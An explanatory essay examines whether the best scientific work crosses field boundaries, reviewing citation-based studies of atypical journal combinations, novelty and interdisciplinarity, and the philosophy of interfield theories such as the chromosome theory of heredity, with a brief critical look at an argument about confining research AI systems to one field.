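# Cross-disciplinary breakthroughs and whether scientific fields confine the best researchers

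## What it means to say that scientific fields are porous

A scientific field, or domain, is a body of problems, methods and literature that a community of researchers shares. Immunology, number theory and labour economics are examples. Universities mostly hire by field, most journals serve a single field, and a doctoral student normally trains in one. Yet some of the most influential results draw on fields that researchers rarely combine. Does the best scientific work regularly cross field boundaries, and if so, what does that imply about the boundaries?

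Scientific fields are porous if ideas, people or effects can easily cross their boundaries, at least in the case of the most capable researchers. Frequent crossing does not show that a boundary has no effect. People often cross national borders, for example, but the borders still determine where most of them live and pay tax.

### Why fields might be natural compartments

Work by the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon gives a good reason to expect real boundaries between fields. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he argued that many complex systems are "nearly decomposable", meaning that interactions are strong within each part and weak, though not negligible, between parts. His example is a building. The outside walls insulate perfectly, the walls between rooms insulate well, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the temperature at first varies a lot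 from cubicle to cubicle, then after a few hours the cubicles within each room will be at nearly the same temperature, while the rooms may still differ widely. After several days the whole building will be at almost the same temperature.

Simon concluded from this that each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is therefore enough. The heat flow can be written as a table of coefficients r_ij, where r_ij is the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of temperature difference. If the cubicles are grouped by room, all the large coefficients fall into square blocks along the diagonal, and those outside the blocks are smaller than some small number ε.

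Simon compared the walls to the boundaries between departments in an organisation, and the philosopher of biology William Wimsatt extended the comparison to scientific fields. *The Ontology of Complex Systems* (Wimsatt, 1994) describes anatomy, physiology and genetics as "perspectives", each with its own variables and its own problems that researchers can solve without outside information. Wimsatt wrote that such perspectives "partition problem-space in a nearly-decomposable fashion". If that is right, specialisation is a sensible response to how the world is structured, because a geneticist can usually ignore most of anatomy and lose little. Wimsatt also accepted that some problems need several perspectives at once, and he expected more of them in complex systems, especially in biology, psychology and the social sciences.

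Simon himself left open whether we understand the world because it is hierarchic, or whether it looks hierarchic because the rest escapes us. Paul Cilliers, who wrote an introduction to a reprint of the paper, thought near-decomposability "a little optimistic" because the links that cut across a hierarchy are nonlinear, which makes their effects difficult to predict in any general way. Even if nature does have boundaries, today's fields may not match them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Levels of Organization in Biology* (2018) recounts an older proposal by Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam that each level of nature, from elementary particles up to social groups, has its own science. But cognitive neuroscience spans several levels, and many disciplines study the multicellular organism.

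Citations allow a rough check of how porous fields are. In *Shorter Distances between Papers over Time Are Due to More Cross-Field References*, Varga (2019) built a table much like Simon's, but with citations between the subject categories of the Web of Science, a large citation database, instead of heat between cubicles. The average share of citations that stayed within their own category fell from 29.8% in 1950 to 18.3% in 2018. The average number of steps needed to get from one paper to another of the same year through shared references also fell, from 5.33 to 3.18. Reference lists more than tripled in length over the period, but comparison with random networks suggested that this could not explain the whole change.

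Boundaries between fields have therefore weakened, but they still exist, since 18.3% is far more than we would expect if citations were spread evenly over a hundred or more categories. Citations also stayed as tightly clustered as before, and Varga thought the new links probably mostly joined categories that were already close. Part of his explanation is that new fields form between the old ones and connect them.

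Nakajima, Sasaki and Aida (2026), in *Declining Modularity of Intellectual Bases During the Emergence of Research Areas*, studied this process in higher-order network science, superstring theory and graph representation learning. They linked two older papers whenever a newer one cited both, then computed the network's modularity, which measures how far links concentrate inside clusters compared with a random network in which each paper keeps its number of links. Modularity fell as each area emerged or changed shape, which fits the idea that separate communities were merging. In graph representation learning it rose again from 2022, which they interpret as the area dividing again. Three chosen cases can't show how common this pattern is, but they suggest that some work that seems to cross between existing fields is the early stage of a new one.

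### Ideas, people and effects

"Porous" covers three kinds of crossing.

- Ideas cross when a paper uses another field's results.
- People cross when a researcher works in a new field.
- Effects cross when pursuing a result in one field changes things outside it.

Ideas, people and effects can cross between scientific fields separately. An economist can borrow an equation from physics without becoming a physicist, and a physicist can join a biology laboratory whether or not any physics turns out to be useful there. Work in one field can also affect what another field studies without any researcher changing fields. Chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons around 1930 as safe refrigerants, and the compounds went on to thin the ozone layer.

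These kinds of crossing also take different amounts of effort. Borrowing a result may take an afternoon of reading, retraining takes years, and a side effect may take no effort from the person who causes it. Evidence that one kind is easy therefore doesn't show that the others are. Nearly all the large datasets cover ideas, because citations record them, and a fair number cover people, because careers can be traced through publications, but effects are much harder to count.

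When ideas move between fields, the direction matters. Dan Shechtman announced the discovery of quasicrystals, solids with a regular but non-repeating structure, in a physics journal in 1984, and won the Nobel Prize in chemistry for it. Szell, Ma and Sinatra (2018), in *Interdisciplinarity*, found that 52% of the work citing the paper was in physics, 27% in engineering and only 10% in chemistry. Those percentages show which fields the idea reached. To learn which fields Shechtman drew on, one would look at the paper's own references.

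### From top research to AI systems

The claim that boundaries do not hold against the best researchers has lately become part of an argument about AI systems that do research, and about whether a developer could confine one to a single field. Confinement here means keeping a system's knowledge, competence or actions within that field. The argument runs:

1. Top scientific work regularly crosses field boundaries.
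2. It does so because crossing helps.
3. A system optimised for research success will therefore cross them too.
4. So such a system cannot be confined to one field.

We can measure how often top work crosses fields by counting, once we have decided what to count. Counting alone can't establish the causal claim that crossing fields helps. Successful researchers tend to have more money, more collaborators and more freedom to explore, so some of them may cross fields because they are already successful. Extending the claim to an optimised system assumes that what helps people, who have limited time to learn, also helps a machine. The conclusion needs further support, because the evidence for the opening premise is mostly about ideas, and a system might use ideas from everywhere while acting in one place.

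### Who counts as a top performer

Researchers identify the best work mainly by citations, prizes, or expert nominations, and the method they choose affects their conclusions about how porous fields are.

Prizes are an attractive way to identify the best research because a committee has judged the work, but many prizes are restricted to one field, so the selection already reflects field boundaries. Szell and colleagues examined 108 papers behind Nobel Prizes in physics, chemistry and physiology or medicine. Sixty had attracted very little interest outside the field of the award. Another 35 had a big impact in that field and at least one other. The remaining 13, all from the chemistry prize, had only limited impact in chemistry. On this count, most of the best work looks rather well contained within its field, though the set leaves out 17 papers that had too few citations after ten years to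 classify.

Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *The Innovative Distinctiveness of Prizewinners and their Networks*, cast a wider net: 7,353 winners of 2,460 prizes, each matched with up to five non-winners from the same discipline and career stage whose publication and citation records were statistically indistinguishable up to the prize. They scored each paper's interdisciplinarity as

Δ = Σ d_ij p_i p_j (summed over all pairs of different categories i and j)

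where p_i and p_j are the shares of citing papers in each category and d_ij is how dissimilar the two categories are. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a paper finds readers in several unlike fields. Prizewinners came out ahead by 0.004, against a baseline of 0.184 in the regression. With 2.8 million observations that is highly significant statistically, but it is a difference of about 2%. The gap between either group and a random sample of scholars was clearer. So interdisciplinary reach goes with being highly cited, and among people who are equally highly cited, it does little to mark out the winners.

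Expert nomination can identify good work that received few citations. But experts know their own field best, so they may overlook or overrate work from other fields.

Citations are by far the most common measure. A hit paper is one among the most cited of its year, or of its field and year, with the cut-off usually at the top 10%, 5% or 1%. Raw counts are unsuitable for comparing fields because reference lists differ in length. Biomedical papers often list over fifty references and mathematics papers typically fewer than twenty, according to *A field- and time-normalized Bayesian approach to measuring the impact* (2024), so biomedicine produces more citations per paper. Citation rates also change from year to year within a field. Szell and colleagues compared their Nobel papers with the 10,000 most cited papers, chosen by raw counts after ten years, which must favour fields with long reference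 lists. Only 220 of the 10,000 were in the region of the map that had no Nobel papers, where papers had an impact on all three sciences or on both physics and the life sciences.

The standard correction is division. In the version that *The normalization of citation counts based on classification systems* (2013) sets out, the normalised count is

c_f = c / c_0

where c is the paper's raw count and c_0 is the average for its field, or for its field and year. Suppose a mathematics paper has 20 citations where the average is 5, and a biomedical paper of the same year has 60 where the average is 30. The mathematics paper scores 4 and the biomedical paper 2, although the biomedical paper has three times the citations. The main alternative is to rank each paper within its field and year and report the percentile, which is how one arrives at a "top 5%" paper. Percentiles are fine for picking out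 hits, but *The misuse of the nonlinear field normalization method* (2023) warns against adding or averaging them across papers.

Normalising citation counts by field can make crossing fields look more beneficial than it is. According to *On the relationship between interdisciplinarity and scientific impact* (2009), papers that cite citation-rich disciplines are more likely to be cited by those disciplines. A mathematics paper that uses biomedical results can therefore collect citations from biomedicine's long reference lists, while the analyst still divides its count by the low average for mathematics. Part of the paper's high score then comes from the method of calculation.

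### How finely to draw the fields

The results of all these measures depend on how we divide science into fields, and there is no natural way to do it. Simon remarked that where we stop partitioning a system is "somewhat arbitrary", and the same is true of science. The 1985 paper that linked a human papillomavirus to cervical cancer, and led to a Nobel Prize in 2008, received only 41 of its 1,134 citations from outside the life sciences. If the life sciences count as one field, it is about as single-field as a paper can be. But that category is huge, and if we split it up, most of the Nobel papers in the life sciences have citations from both immunology and cell biology.

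Published figures for how often citations cross fields can differ widely because studies define the home field differently. Varga reports that an average of 18.3% of citations stay within the home field, while *Co-citations in context* (2019) quotes earlier work giving a range of about 39% to 89% for eight specialties in 2006. In *Analyzing Journal Category Assignment Using a Paper-level Classification System* (2023), the diversity of a single journal also depends on how finely subjects are classified.

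Official categories also fit some fields better than others. *Periodical embeddings uncover hidden interdisciplinary patterns in the subject classification scheme* (2025) compares the categories of Scopus, another large database, with how journals cite each other. The categories match citation patterns well in mathematics and statistics. But Scopus puts ophthalmology and dermatology in broad medical categories, even though their citation patterns differ from those of mainstream medicine, so an analyst using these categories would miss any crossing between these fields.

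There is no single correct level of detail for dividing science into fields. *A systematic empirical comparison of different approaches for normalizing citation impact indicators* (2013) makes this point about normalisation, where treating all of science as one field and treating every paper as its own field are equally useless, and no clear rule picks a level in between. These extremes are just as bad for measuring how often research crosses fields, because a single field leaves no boundary to cross and a field per paper makes every citation a crossing.

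Finer categories do not always reveal more crossing, either. In a map of the aerodynamics literature, *Knowledge Manifold Optimization for Scientific Discovery* (2026) identifies several spots that seemed to lie between research areas only because broad smoothing had averaged distant areas together. At finer resolution, these spots fell within a single area, while two stronger candidates remained mixed. The method scores each spot under three views and takes the harmonic mean, so a low score in one view pulls down the overall score. It seems sensible to give any claim of crossing more weight if it holds at several resolutions than if it appears at only one. Another way to rely less on official categories is to look for atypical combinations, pairs of journals that papers cite together less often than chance would predict, although a journal is itself a small category.

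## The view that high-impact research combines distant fields

Many economists and sociologists see discovery as recombination, or joining existing ideas to make a new one. The view goes back to the economist Joseph Schumpeter. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, quote a later version by Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, who wrote that novelty in art, science or practical life consists largely of "a recombination of conceptual and physical materials that were previously in existence". Combining those materials in a way nobody has tried fails more often than putting them to well-understood uses, but it is also more likely to produce a major breakthrough.

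The view emphasizes distant fields because researchers have presumably tried most of the obvious combinations within their own field, so the untried ones should lie mostly between fields. Many such combinations are possible, since the roughly 15,600 journals in the Web of Science can form about 122 million pairs. The view would also explain why newcomers to a field sometimes do so well. Wang and colleagues give the example of Leo Szilard, a physicist who switched to biology.

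Their main example is a 2001 discovery about how the drug valproic acid works. Doctors had long prescribed it for epilepsy and bipolar disorder and knew that it could cause birth defects, but nobody knew its mechanism. Peter Klein and colleagues connected the literature on the drug with research on gene regulation, which had found that an enzyme called histone deacetylase holds back gene activity. They guessed that valproic acid blocks this enzyme, and their experiments confirmed it. Other researchers already knew that blocking the enzyme can stop cancer cells from multiplying, so the result also led to numerous studies of valproic acid as a cancer drug. Klein's paper was the first to cite the journal *Gene Expression* together with the *Journal of Clinical Psychiatry*.

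The modest form of the recombination view is that new ideas draw on old ones. Hardly anyone would deny this, but it doesn't require combining different fields, since a mathematician who joins two lemmas from the same textbook is recombining too. The bolder form is that combinations do better when their parts come from distant fields. Even supporters such as Wang and colleagues point out that a breakthrough can also come from a new observation, a new instrument or a newly discovered species.

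### Counting unusual pairs of journals

The best-known test of the bolder claim uses journals as stand-ins for bodies of knowledge. *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi and three colleagues, 2013) analyzed 17.9 million papers in the Web of Science and measured how unusual each paper's combination of cited journals was.

1. Take every pair of references in a paper's bibliography and note the two journals. Then count how often each pair of journals occurs across all the papers of that year.
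2. Shuffle the citations between papers by computer. Every paper keeps its number of references, every cited paper keeps its number of citations, and the spread of citations over the years stays the same, but otherwise chance decides who cites whom. Do this ten times.
3. Compare the real count for each pair of journals with the counts from the shuffled networks.

The comparison takes the form of a z-score:

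z = (F_obs − F_exp) / σ

where F_obs is the number of times the pair really occurred, F_exp is its average count in the shuffled networks and σ is the standard deviation of those counts. A positive score means that papers cite the two journals together more often than chance would predict, and a negative score marks an atypical combination. In 1980, for example, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* had a z-score of 21.55 with *Experientia*, a very conventional pairing, and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*.

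Uzzi and colleagues summarise each paper's z-scores with two numbers, the median and the 10th percentile. The median describes the paper's typical pair, and a paper has high median conventionality if its median is in the upper half among all papers. The 10th percentile describes the paper's more unusual pairs. If it is below zero, roughly a tenth or more of the pairs are atypical, and the paper has tail novelty.

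A few unusual references can be enough to reach that threshold. A paper that cites thirty journals has 435 journal pairs. If one of the journals comes from a distant field and pairs atypically with all the others, 29 of the pairs are atypical, or 7%. A second such journal brings the number to at least 56, or 13%, which is enough. So a chemistry paper could have tail novelty because of two references to journals in distant fields, even if the other 28 are to journals that chemists usually cite.

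Most papers were very conventional. In the 1990s, half had a median z-score above 99.5, fewer than 3% had a negative median, and 40.7% had tail novelty.

Uzzi and colleagues then looked at hit papers, defined as the top 5% of papers by citations over eight years. Among papers from 1990 to 2000 with both high median conventionality and tail novelty, 9.11% were hits, nearly twice the background rate. The rate was 5.82% for papers with high conventionality alone, 5.33% for those with tail novelty alone, and 2.05% for those with neither.

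Tail novelty goes with an extra 3.3 percentage points and high conventionality with an extra 3.8, and each figure is about the same whether or not the paper has the other feature. If anything, the familiar part matters slightly more than the unusual part, and papers with unusual references but no conventional core do only a little better than average.

Uzzi and colleagues suggest that conventionality helps because readers find new ideas easier to absorb when scientists present them in familiar terms. Newton presented his laws of gravitation using accepted geometry, although his newly developed calculus had been important in finding them, and Darwin opened the *Origin of Species* with the breeding of dogs, cattle and birds. A more mundane explanation is that a paper with a very conventional core belongs to a busy research area, where many people could cite it.

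The pattern also held when hits were defined as the top 1% or top 10% of papers, and when the analysis controlled for field. These controls matter because the main analysis used one cut-off for hits across all of science, which favours fields with long reference lists. In regressions that sorted papers into eleven bands of conventionality, papers with tail novelty had higher impact in every band, and impact peaked between the 85th and 95th percentiles of conventionality.

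Teams found the successful mix more often than individuals. Tail novelty appeared in 49.7% of papers by three or more authors, compared with about 36% of single-author papers, while median conventionality was similar. Uzzi and colleagues link this to the burden of knowledge, the growing amount a researcher must learn before reaching the frontier. A team can have specialists' depth and still draw on more than one specialty. However, the raw gap might partly reflect differences between fields, since solo work is more common in some than in others. Larger teams also had more hits at nearly every mix of novelty and conventionality, so unusual combinations can't fully explain their success.

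### What share of hits have unusual combinations

A hit rate is the chance that a paper of a certain type will succeed. To find what share of successful papers are of that type, we also need to know how common the type is. The four groups in the study make up 6.7%, 23%, 26% and 44% of papers, though we inferred which percentage belongs to which group. For the table, we multiplied each group's percentage by its hit rate, then divided by the sum of these products for all four groups.

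| Type of paper | Hit rate | Share of papers | Share of all hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| High conventionality, tail novelty | 9.11% | 6.7% | about 12% |
| High conventionality, no tail novelty | 5.82% | 44% | about 51% |
| Low conventionality, tail novelty | 5.33% | 26% | about 28% |
| Low conventionality, no tail novelty | 2.05% | 23% | about 9% |

Matched in this way, the group sizes give an overall hit rate of 5.03%, almost exactly the expected 5%. Another matching, which gives the best group 26% of papers and nearly half of all hits, comes just as close but is implausible. It implies that the more conventional papers had tail novelty four times as often as the less conventional ones, whereas a paper whose typical pair is very common should have fewer rare pairs. *New and atypical combinations* (Fontana, Iori and colleagues, 2020) reports a strong negative correlation between the two scores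 among physics papers. The shares are still approximate, because the group sizes put tail novelty at about 33% of papers, well below the 40.7% reported for the 1990s.

On these figures, papers with tail novelty make up about 33% of all papers and about 40% of hits, so about 60% of hits have no tail novelty. The most successful type of paper accounts for about 12% of hits.

In the data from Uzzi and colleagues, a paper in the best group has almost double the usual chance of becoming a hit, but seven in eight hits come from outside that group. Similarly, people who buy ten lottery tickets win ten times as often as people who buy one, but if hardly anyone buys ten, most winners will have bought one. The data show that one type of paper succeeds more often, but the claim that top work regularly crosses field boundaries needs something closer to a systematic pattern, in which most or nearly all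 hits are of that type.

These findings don't show that the other 60% of hits stayed within one field, because journals from different fields are often cited together. Only 40.1% of interdisciplinary journal pairs were atypical in the 1990s. Papers cited the remaining pairs together at least as often as chance would predict, presumably because many fields regularly draw on each other. A paper can therefore cross fields and still count as conventional. Tail novelty is a poor guide to whether a paper crosses fields, though it is somewhat better at identifying papers that cross them in unusual ways.

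### Impact and the distance between fields

Larivière, Haustein and Börner (2015), in *Long-Distance Interdisciplinarity Leads to Higher Scientific Impact*, measured the distance between fields directly, using a map that places 554 subdisciplines closer together the more references and keywords their journals share. They studied 9.2 million papers from 2000 to 2012 that cited at least two subdisciplines. For each pair of subdisciplines, they compared the citations of papers that cited both with the average for all papers from the same year that cited the first, and then with the average for those that cited the second. This guards against much of the bias from heavily cited fields, because a mathematics paper that cites medicine is compared with other papers that cite medicine as well as with other papers that cite mathematics.

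Larivière and colleagues sorted the pairs into ten groups by distance. In the nearest group, papers received 1.26 times the expected number of citations on average, and the figure rose at every step to 1.72 in the farthest. The medians support the bolder claim less strongly, because they rise from 1.20 in the nearest group to 1.48 in the seventh, but only to 1.50 in the tenth. Larivière's team attributes the rise in the farthest groups mainly to a few highly cited pairs.

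Some of the highest-scoring pairs are odd. The top score, 27.53, is for child abuse when papers cite it together with leukaemia, and thoracic surgery with air quality scores 27.22. These scores may come from a handful of very widely cited surveys of global health, which cite research on almost every disease and hazard. It is hard to believe that they reflect a fruitful exchange of ideas between the subjects.

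The counting method also gives a lot of weight to papers that cite many subdisciplines. A paper that cites n subdisciplines enters the calculation n² − n times, so one that cites ten counts 90 times and one that cites two counts twice. Each pair of subdisciplines has the same weight in its distance group, whether 30 papers cite it or half a million do. The average over all pairs is 1.54, so nearly any combination looks better than expected. The trend with distance could still be true, but we can't expect the average paper with distant references to get 72% more citations.

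The trend also varies by field. Larivière and colleagues compared the average scores of distant and close pairs in each discipline. Distant pairs scored about twice as high in the humanities and 1.42 times as high in the social sciences, but the two were practically equal in chemistry, brain research and the medical specialties. Distance makes little difference in medicine on average, even though most of the large increases in citations from a famous paper would show up there.

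It was ordinary for papers in the same study to cross small boundaries, since only 17.2% cited a single subdiscipline. Papers that cited only one received 0.66 times the average citations for their subdiscipline and year. Those that cited four were about average, and those that cited five or more were above it. But part of this increase may come from the length of the reference list alone, because longer lists usually cover more subdisciplines and papers with longer lists also tend to attract more citations.

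Earlier research was less favourable to this view. Larivière and colleagues review a study of 37,000 papers from two British universities in which the highly cited papers were not the most interdisciplinary. In another study they review, of the natural and medical sciences, papers in journals with more than one disciplinary label had fewer citations than papers in journals with only one.

### First-time combinations

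A pair of journals can be rare without being new. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for pairs that no paper since 1980 had cited together, in 661,643 papers published in 2001. They also gave more weight to pairs that were harder to make. To estimate the difficulty, they listed how often papers from the previous three years had cited each journal alongside every other journal, and compared the two lists with the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists have the same proportions and 0 when they have nothing in common. The novelty of a paper is then

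Novelty = Σ (1 − COS_ij) (summed over all new pairs of journals i and j)

so two journals that often appear with the same third journals add little, and two journals from separate worlds add nearly 1. The valproic acid paper cited 42 journals, which make 861 pairs. Nine of the pairs were new, and its score of 6.89 put it in the top 1% of its field for novelty.

To screen out trivial combinations, Wang and colleagues excluded the less cited half of all journals and counted a pair as new only if a later paper reused it within three years. The second condition makes the measure depend partly on hindsight, because a combination that nobody reused does not count as new. They did check how much their results depended on these choices.

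About 89% of papers had no first-time pairs, and most of the rest had only one. Wang and colleagues called a paper highly novel if its score was in the top 1% of its subject category, and moderately novel if it had at least one first-time pair but a lower score.

After controls for field, number of authors, international collaboration and length of reference list, highly novel papers had 18% higher odds than papers with no new pair of reaching the top 10% by citations rather than the middle 80%. But their odds of landing in the bottom 10% were also 15% higher. Over fifteen years, the odds of becoming a top 1% paper were 57% higher for highly novel papers and 13% higher for moderately novel ones.

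Being highly novel raises a paper's chance of reaching the top 1% from about 1% to about 1.6%. Since highly novel papers are rare, the adjusted odds imply that nearly nine in ten of the top 1% papers had no first-time pair.

Highly novel papers were less likely than others to be in the top 1% by citations when citations were counted over less than three years, and they became more likely only from the fourth year. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years. Novel papers also appeared in journals with lower impact factors than comparable papers did. Funders and hiring committees that rely on early citations would therefore tend to miss them, as would any study of crossing fields that counts citations over only two or three years.

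Highly novel papers had 95% higher odds of being among the papers that other fields cited most, but no significant advantage in their home field. Moderately novel papers did slightly worse in their home field than papers with no new pair. Wang and colleagues think a field's established ways of thinking make its members resist novel approaches.

Some of the 57% could come from judging citations by the standards of a paper's home field, which favors papers that borrow from a field where citations are more common. Resistance in the home field may also contribute. Highly novel papers were at first cited less there and caught up after about seven years, which gives some support to that explanation.

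About 96% of new journal pairs were cross-disciplinary, meaning that the two journals had no subject category in common, but fewer than 8% of cross-disciplinary pairs were new. Most cross-disciplinary pairs had therefore been made before, and results for the rare new ones are weak evidence about the rest.

### What counts as chance

The z-score depends heavily on how one defines chance. The shuffle that Uzzi and colleagues used could replace a reference to quantum physics with one from entomology or classical literature, as long as the year matched. No physicist picks references like that. In *Co-citations in context*, a 2019 re-analysis, a set of applied physics papers from 1985 had a single reference to genetics and heredity before shuffling and 1,496 after one shuffle against the whole database.

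With such a baseline, almost any pair of journals from the same field will look far more common than chance, and pairs from different fields will tend to look rare. The re-analysis therefore took sets of papers on immunology, metabolism and applied physics from 1985, 1995 and 2005, and shuffled references only among those cited within the same set. Each set still included some work from other fields, as immunologists do cite such work, and kept roughly the mix of subjects that real papers have. The restricted shuffle matched the real counts much better. In immunology, it switched 28.6% of journal pairs between conventional and atypical.

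The pattern that had seemed universal did not hold in every field. For 1995, papers with high conventionality and no tail novelty were the most likely to reach the top 1% in immunology and metabolism, while in applied physics it was papers with tail novelty and low conventionality. The result in applied physics also varied by year. When the top 10% counted as hits, papers with tail novelty alone did best in 1995, with 12.3% against 10.9% for papers with both features, but papers with both did better in 1985 and 2005. Across the whole database, the original result held.

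Uzzi and colleagues reported that their pattern held across 243 fields, but an earlier critique by Kevin Boyack and Richard Klavans (2014), which the re-analysis describes, found that papers with both ingredients had the highest hit rate in only 64.4% of them. Boyack and Klavans also found that three multidisciplinary journals accounted for 9.4% of all atypical pairs. A general journal publishes work from every field, so citing it can create an atypical pair even when the paper doesn't draw on a distant field. If the journal is also prestigious, papers that cite it may do well for reasons unrelated to combining fields.

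The right baseline depends on the question. Shuffling within immunology shows whether a pair is unusual for immunologists, while shuffling across all of science comes closer to showing whether it joins distant literatures. The re-analysis therefore leaves open whether distant combinations help on average across science. But its three fields are enough to undermine the idea that such combinations help in every field, since conventional papers in immunology and metabolism did at least as well without the unusual references.

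### Whether prize-winning papers stand out

Another test of these measures is whether they pick out work that experts regard as groundbreaking. Fontana and colleagues tried this on 230,854 papers that the American Physical Society published between 1985 and 2005, using physics subject codes instead of journals. Their test set had 61 papers linked to Nobel Prizes or included in the society's lists of milestones.

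The 61 papers scored no higher than average on either measure. Their mean atypicality was 0.62, the same as for the whole sample. Sixteen were in the top 20%, where chance would put about twelve, and none was in the top 1%. On the measure of first-time pairs, 44 scored zero. The papers recognized by the 1997 prize for cooling and trapping atoms with laser light, for example, drew on a narrow range of subjects.

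Fontana and colleagues explain this by distinguishing what researchers combine from how they combine it. Diamond and graphite are both made of carbon atoms, but the atoms are bonded differently. A reference list shows which earlier work a paper draws on but not how the paper combines it, so the list can fail to reveal a new idea made from familiar parts.

Fontana and colleagues also found that atypicality was almost the same as interdisciplinarity, with a correlation of 0.91 between atypicality and the average distance between the subjects a paper cites. Randomly shuffling the references barely changed the distribution of scores based on first-time pairs and did not significantly change their relationship with citations. They conclude that the atypicality measure does not separate novelty from interdisciplinarity, and that the measure based on first-time pairs largely reflects the structure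 of the citation network.

If atypicality measures how far apart a paper's sources are, it is still useful for studying field boundaries. By that measure, celebrated physics papers combined distant parts of physics no more than ordinary ones did. In the full sample, citations rose with distance up to a point and then fell. The data have a serious gap, however, because they include only citations between the society's own journals. An idea that a physicist borrowed from biology would not show up.

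Novelty can also be measured from a paper's text instead of its reference list. In *Beyond Citations*, Arts, Melluso and Veugelers (2025) searched the titles and abstracts of 75 million papers for words, phrases and combinations of them that had never appeared before. They compared 584 Nobel Prize papers with control papers from the same journal, year and subfield. In regressions, new words, new phrases and new combinations each distinguished the prize papers from the controls, while atypical and first-time pairs of cited journals did not. The number of new phrases worked best. "Polymerase chain reaction", for instance, first appeared in a 1986 paper by Kary Mullis, who won the chemistry prize for inventing the method.

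Arts and colleagues compared papers within the same journals, many of which are presumably selective, so unusual combinations might still help a paper get into such a journal. But their result suggests that prize-winning work stands out more for what it introduces than for which journals it cites together. A new combination of phrases also need not cross a field boundary. For example, one of their combinations pairs "dendritic cell" with "macrophage", two kinds of immune cell.

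The most favourable recent evidence for combining distant ideas comes from a different way of adding up the distances between them. In *Beyond Pairwise Distance*, Xiang, Welke and colleagues (2026) argue that averages and percentiles of pairwise distances ignore how a paper's ideas fit together as a whole. Suppose one paper has four concepts, A to D, where A is close to B and C is close to D, but the two pairs are far apart. In a second paper, all four concepts are a medium distance from each other. The average pairwise distance can be the same for both papers, but the shortest route through all four concepts is 5 units long in the first and 9 in the second, because the first needs only one long jump. Xiang and colleagues use the length of this route as their novelty score. Another measure, surprise, also treats a paper's contents as a whole, and it matters more for studies of researchers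 who enter a distant field.

They calculated the score for 27 million biomedical papers, using medicine's standard subject headings as the concepts, and tested it on 172 Nobel Prize papers with matched controls. They measured the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen Nobel paper above a randomly chosen control, where 0.5 is chance. Averages and percentiles of pairs scored between 0.48 and 0.54, while the route length scored up to 0.59. On a much larger set of papers that experts had recommended as novel, the route length scored up to 0.61.

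Nobel papers in biomedicine seem to range more widely than comparable papers, but only slightly. Some of the difference could come from the number of concepts in each paper, since each added concept tends to lengthen the route through them. Xiang and colleagues describe controls for year and subfield in this test, but none for the number of concepts.

Xiang and colleagues also compared their measure with the text measures from Arts and colleagues, this time controlling for factors such as abstract length. Route length was slightly better at finding papers that experts had recommended, scoring 0.65 against 0.64. The text measures did better on Nobel papers, with 0.67 for new combinations of phrases against 0.61 for the best version of the route measure. Xiang and colleagues think this is because prize-winning papers often introduce concepts that have no established heading yet, which a score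 based on the distance between existing concepts can't capture.

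## The view that fields stay distinct but can be joined

Some philosophers of science have used historical cases to study how discoveries connect fields, something reference lists can't show. They argue that a theory can join two fields while leaving both intact. If they are right, a discovery that crosses a boundary is not by itself evidence that the boundary is weak.

The best-known version of this view is in *Interfield Theories* (1977), by the philosophers Lindley Darden and Nancy Maull. They define a field by its central problem, the facts that bear on that problem, expectations about what sort of explanation would solve it, and techniques for investigating it. In genetics, for example, the central problem is to explain how organisms inherit characteristics, and the classic technique is controlled breeding. In cytology, the study of cells, researchers mainly use microscopes to find out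 what kinds of cell there are and what the structures inside them do.

Darden and Maull leave departments, journals and careers out of this definition because they want to explain changes in ideas. The definition also makes clear why fields have limits. A field's techniques cannot answer some of the questions that arise in it, however good the researcher is.

An interfield theory states relations between the things two fields study. Darden and Maull describe four kinds of relation, which can overlap:

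- One field can locate something that the other has postulated, as cytologists did for genes.
- It can identify what the thing is made of. Biochemists did this for a substance that geneticists had inferred from the behaviour of mutant bacteria.
- It can describe the structure of something whose function the other field studies. Physical chemists work out the shapes of molecules, for example, and biochemists find out what the molecules do.
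- It can supply the causes of effects that the other field observes, as when a change in an enzyme's shape alters its activity.

Researchers are likely to produce such a theory when they already know the fields are related, when both fields cover aspects of the same phenomenon, and when researchers in one field have a question they can't answer with their own techniques.

### The chromosome theory of heredity

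The main example is the theory that genes are parts of chromosomes. By 1903, geneticists and cytologists were both studying heredity, but they knew different things about it. Geneticists crossed plants and animals, counted how many offspring had each characteristic, and inferred that parents pass on hereditary units, now called genes. They knew a good deal about how genes behaved, but breeding experiments couldn't show them where in the cell genes were.

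Cytologists could see chromosomes, which are dark-staining bodies in the cell nucleus, and many of them thought that chromosomes carried the hereditary material. But they could not find out how a chromosome produced particular characteristics. Genes, in contrast, had known functions but were still hypothetical.

Walter Sutton and Theodor Boveri independently noticed that genes and chromosomes behave alike. Both come in pairs, with one member from each parent, and each egg or sperm receives only one member of each pair. According to Russell (1930), Sutton seems to have been the first to draw the complete parallel. Sutton and Boveri proposed that genes are in or on the chromosomes, which would explain these similarities.

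The theory led to predictions in both directions. Geneticists knew that many characteristics assort independently, so you can't predict a pea plant's seed shape from its seed colour, for instance. Sutton reported that cytologists had believed that when an animal made eggs or sperm, the chromosomes from its mother separated as a set from those from its father. That belief was incompatible with independent assortment.

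Breeding results showed that genes assort independently. If genes are on chromosomes, each pair of chromosomes must separate independently too, so an animal with n pairs can make 2^n combinations in its eggs or sperm, which is 16 for a fruit fly with its four pairs. Cytologists had thought that the maternal chromosomes all went into one egg or sperm and the paternal ones into another, which would allow only two kinds. The breeding results corrected this mistake, even though only cytologists could see chromosomes, and later observations of chromosomes confirmed the random mixing.

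Cytology led to a prediction about genetics as well. Organisms have far more genes than chromosomes, so Sutton and Boveri expected some genes to share a chromosome and so be inherited together, contrary to independent assortment. Geneticists then found such linked genes.

The theory also gave new importance to chiasmata, the points where paired chromosomes intertwine. Cytologists had already noticed them but knew of no function and paid them little attention. According to a summary on PhilArchive, the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan had been a major sceptic of the idea that genes are located on chromosomes. He later connected chiasmata with the finding that linked genes are sometimes inherited separately. Further research showed that chromosomes do exchange segments at these points.

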